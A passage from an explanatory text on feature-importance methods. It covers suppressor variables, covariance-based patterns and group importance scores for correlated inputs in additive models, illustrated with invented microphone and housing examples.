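| Each input alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| MCI | 1 | 0.5 |
| Removal importance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| UMFI with linear cleaning | 0.5 | 0 |

MCI and UMFI both preserve an input's score when it is copied, so no test with copies would have revealed their disagreement about the two microphones. MCI gives the outdoor microphone half as much credit as the indoor one, while UMFI gives it none because it first removes the traffic from the indoor recording.

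Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) used examples of this kind in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn that a model of brain activity can give a large weight to a sensor that records nothing of interest. As a remedy, they multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs to get what they call a pattern. The microphones have weights of 1 and −1, and their pattern is 1 and 0 after suitable scaling.

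The pattern also handles exact copies well. If floor area and its copy have weights of 3 and −1, or any other pair that adds up to 2, the pattern gives both columns the full weight of 2. But each entry is only the covariance between one input and the model's output. That is why the pattern avoids crediting suppressors, and also why it misses effects that depend on a combination of inputs. For a model that computes an exclusive-or, it would give both inputs zero.

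Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that a range of popular methods give in a two-input classification problem. Most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance. The researchers consider this a serious limitation because readers may conclude that the input is related to the outcome. That criticism applies when a scientist is looking for signs of a disease. But an engineer who asks what the model uses should see the outdoor microphone get credit, because the model subtracts its recording and would predict worse without it.

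Suppressors also show why Caraker and colleagues were right to call equal division within a correlated group a chosen target. That target matched how they generated their data. The two microphones have a correlation of 0.71, but none of the methods in the table gives them equal scores. Measures of unevenness within a group depend on the equal-division target, so they are evidence about quality only where the inputs play equal roles. Caraker and colleagues' findings on stability are more general, because checking whether rankings agree across retrained models requires no expected score.

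### Reporting correlated inputs as a group

An analyst can avoid choosing a division by reporting one score for the whole group. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, define such a score for models that add up a separate function $f_j$ of each input. An input's importance is its average absolute contribution over the $n$ training rows. For a group $G$, they add the contributions within each row before taking the absolute value:

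$$I_G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{j\in G}f_j(x_{ij})\Bigr|.$$

One test of the definition used a million rows of data containing a feature and an exact copy of it. The outcome was 1 if the original feature plus some random noise exceeded 5, and 0 otherwise. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which splits shared signal evenly by design. It learned half of the signal from each column, and the importance of the two columns as a group was about twice that of either one.

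For exact copies, the formula gives the right total even when a model splits the signal unevenly between them, as with contributions of 9 and −3. The analyst can define groups after training, and an input can belong to several groups.

Inputs whose contributions oppose each other are harder to summarise. In this invented example, a model makes predictions for two houses:

| Inputs reported together | House 1 | House 2 | Importance |
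|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +5 | −5 | 5 |
| Number of rooms | +3 | −3 | 3 |
| Maintenance cost | −4 | +4 | 4 |
| Floor area and rooms | +8 | −8 | 8 |
| Floor area and maintenance cost | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| All three | +4 | −4 | 4 |

Floor area is in both the most important pair and the least important pair. The pair of floor area and rooms also scores higher than all three inputs together, so it is hard to express a group's importance as a share of the model's total. Bosschieter and colleagues acknowledge that a group's importance can exceed the total in what they call pathological settings.

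One of their simulations produced strong cancellation. They set $z=x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is random noise between −2 and 2, and made the outcome 1 when $x$ was greater than $z$. The group of $x$ and $z$ scored lower than either input alone, although the model had no other inputs and predicted almost perfectly. If $z$ were left as it was, the outcome would depend only on the sign of $\delta$, and $x$ would be a suppressor, useful because subtracting it from $z$ leaves $\delta$. The researchers also rescaled $z$ to run from 0 to 10, which can give $x$ its own relationship with the outcome, so this may not be a pure case of suppression. Either way, a low group score can hide inputs that the model relies on heavily. Listing the members' own scores beside the group's score would reveal the cancellation.

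In additive models, the choice of groups doesn't affect the scores of inputs outside the groups, but it can affect their Shapley values when the analyst treats each group as a single player. Suppose salary, take-home pay and tax paid each reveal an applicant's income completely. If the analyst treats them as three separate inputs, each scores a third of the total. If the analyst groups take-home pay with tax, salary's score rises to a half, although neither the data nor the model has changed.

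Correlation alone often doesn't determine which features belong in a group. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.28. In that case, a threshold of 0.7 would group B with A and B with C, but not A with C. The same threshold would also put the two microphones in one group. The group's score would correctly describe how useful the pair is, but it wouldn't show that only one of them records the speaker.

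Groups based on subject matter don't need a threshold. For a dataset on depressive symptoms, Bosschieter and colleagues grouped inputs into domains such as sleep, traumatic experiences and social support. But defining groups after training lets an analyst search for a group that ranks first, and 20 inputs can form more than a million different groups. Choosing the groups before computing any scores prevents this, and repeating the analysis with a second reasonable grouping shows how much the ranking depends on the grouping.
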